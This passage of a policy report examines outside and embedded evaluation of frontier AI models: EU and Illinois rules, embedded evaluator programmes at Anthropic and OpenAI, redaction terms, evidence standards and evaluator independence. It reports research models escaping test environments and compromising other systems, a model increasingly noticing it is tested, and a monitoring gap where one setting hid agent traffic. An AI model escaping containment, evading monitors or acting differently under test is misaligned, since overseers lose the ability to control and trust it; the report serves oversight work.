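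Providers can reasonably resist an unlimited right to test. A rival could collect millions of answers to train its own model and call it benchmarking, and an attacker could claim to be studying jailbreaks. The proposed conditions would exclude some of these cases, but each has a drawback. A ban on commercial aims could shut out paid auditors, who may be best equipped to do the work. If testers had to give notice before a test, a provider could send their requests to a better model or a stricter filter, so notice afterwards would be safer. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't by itself stop a provider from closing a tester's account.

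### Legal duties in the EU and Illinois

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two rules that now require companies to involve outsiders. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

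Neither duty gives the public a right to see prompts, answers or item scores. An auditor who checks compliance might only need to confirm that a company ran the tests it had promised, without recomputing the results. If the hypothetical developer had promised to test Model A for harmful answers, the auditor could correctly report that it had done so even if the 96% figure was wrong.

The EU code is also vague about what evaluators may see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They add that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. A company could decide that a week with an API key is "appropriate" when an evaluator might expect the complete logs.

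The companies' own safety policies give them similar discretion. Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for third-party evaluations "when available and feasible".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API shortly before release, so they miss much of what happens inside a company. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting the incidents but observes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

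Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Training records can show what a test of the final model would miss. In one study that Charnock, Williams and their co-authors cite, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% early in a stage of training to over 20% later. A model could also learn to stop mentioning it, and a tester who saw only the final version would see no sign of the change.

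An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored. An outsider with only an API key would have had little chance of finding this.

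In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Several arrangements followed.

| Evaluator | Company | Scale | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks from building and using Anthropic's models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
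| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR staff at Anthropic have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

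OpenAI started its programme on November 16, 2026, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems. Some will see run records as this report defines them. METR can sample records of the model's attempts at training and evaluation tasks, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal evaluations. But OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they may not help a customer who wants to know whether a published refusal rate is right.

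The pilot also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

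OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed the accord, describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording doesn't specify whether auditors will see run records. If OpenAI's programme satisfies the pledge, access depends on what each company agrees with each evaluator, and a company might also satisfy the pledge with an auditor who reads only policies and summaries.

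### What the companies can redact

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

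METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. This is much better than a report that looks complete but isn't. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

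At OpenAI, Apollo works under different terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

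Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had run a safety test ten times and published the best result. Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or the logs of the other nine runs before reporting this. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes complete run records more important, because they may be the only other way to establish what happened.

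More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have signed an open letter with stricter conditions, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A time limit would suit run records because details of a training run that may be very valuable to a rival this year may have little commercial value in three years, when researchers could still use them to check whether the evaluators had been right.

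### Access, evidence and claims

Even generous access doesn't guarantee that outside evaluators' work will be useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that it is. If six experts spend four months inside a company and report nothing alarming, the model may be safe, the experts may have searched poorly, or the company may not have cooperated.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, accepts that readers will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust every difficult judgement. Talking privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult, so published evidence would let companies copy safety methods that work elsewhere. It would also let scientists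 without a stake in faster development join the debate, and readers could see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

METR's report on Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code, so an outsider can follow the reasoning but can't repeat the analysis.

Apollo prefers to start from specific claims. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For the OpenAI pilot, the claims are that:

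- training did not encourage models to subvert control
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

One clear transcript of attempted subversion would refute the developer's claim about internal use. That gives the claim an advantage over a promise to "take safety seriously," which no evidence could refute.

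Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this. In Cotra's view, companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too broad and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra argues that evaluators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do, because a company could otherwise pass an assessment by choosing claims that leave out its worst problem.

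Apollo's four claims are more precise than most, but they are much easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose evaluators read 1,000 transcripts, picked at random from a million internal sessions, and find no attempted subversion. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, so as many as 3,000 sessions could still contain an attempt. This limit assumes that the evaluators would recognise every attempt they read. A careful report would give the number of transcripts, how the evaluators chose them and the resulting limit, because evaluators could write "we found no evidence" after reading ten transcripts or a million.

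The two approaches suit different questions. The invented developer's 96% is a narrow claim about a named snapshot, a fixed set of requests and a known judge, so an evaluator with the records can test it directly. Whether Model A might one day resist its developer's control is a much more open question, and Cotra's approach is less likely to miss something important there. In either case, the evaluator needs the underlying records, and the public needs enough of them to see how the evaluator reached a conclusion. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

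### The independence of evaluators

When outsiders can't see the evidence, they have more reason to ask who paid the evaluator and who might hire its staff next. The open letter asks that evaluators not belong to AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and take no payment that depends on the findings. It also asks for protection from retaliation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

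The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it: its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one. The standard also can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That problem would remain under almost any contract in which the company decides who gets access. A law could reduce it by letting a regulator choose the evaluator.

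Goodfire's work with OpenAI shows why pending deals between an assessor and a lab matter. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing may well be a sign of independence, but a reader of Goodfire's findings would want to know about the offer. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.
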